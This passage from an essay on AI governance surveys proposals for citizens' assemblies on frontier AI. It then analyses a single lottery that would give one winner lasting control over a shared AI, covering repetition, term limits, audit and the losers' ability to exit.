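Other proposals give assemblies a more specific job. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the speed of AI development. They argue that rival companies and countries would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, and that evaluators hired by the companies cannot provide that trust. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits on officials before an emergency and judge afterwards whether those officials acted legitimately.

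National proposals are more modest. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI in June 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a call for a permanent one in Britain. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* has the most ambitious design, in which several juries drawn by lot would oversee different risks of highly capable AI and another jury would resolve conflicts between them. Because this design uses many draws, no single draw would matter very much.

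### One draw for lasting control

A group could instead hold one lottery and let the winner decide what a shared AI does from then on. Little seems to have been written for or against this. The closest proposal is the version of random dictatorship in which developers draw one person by lot and build a model around that person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat it as a training rule and do not discuss giving anyone lasting power. Mowbray and Gollmann's version of the Venetian rules would choose a leader for a computer network, which is a different problem from choosing whose wishes the computers serve.

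Four facts about such a draw would determine how far it resembles filling an office by lot:

1. **Whether the draw is repeated.** Suppose three groups have chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent. With a draw every year, the smallest group would have about a 65 percent chance of winning at least once in ten years. With only one draw, it has a 90 percent chance of never winning.
2. **Whether the term ends.** An Athenian magistrate served for a year, and even a doge elected for life left office when he died. An AI trained on somebody's wishes could go on following them after that person had died or changed their mind.
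3. **Whether anyone can audit or remove the holder.** Athenian officials faced votes on their conduct and an audit of their accounts. To hold the winner of an AI lottery to account, other people would need to be able to inspect the system and override it. They would have to secure that power before the draw, because the winner might refuse it afterwards.
4. **Whether the losers can leave.** Someone who dislikes one chatbot can use another. If the AI ran a country's courts or welfare payments, the losers might have to emigrate to escape it, and if it controlled the whole world they would have nowhere to go.

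The groups could still bargain before a single draw, and would have good reason to, since they could lose so much. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, the draw selects an option, so a compromise that everyone votes for is certain to win. If the draw selects a person, the winner can promise a compromise beforehand and abandon it once in control. To prevent this, the groups would need to build the agreement into the AI before anyone knew who had won.
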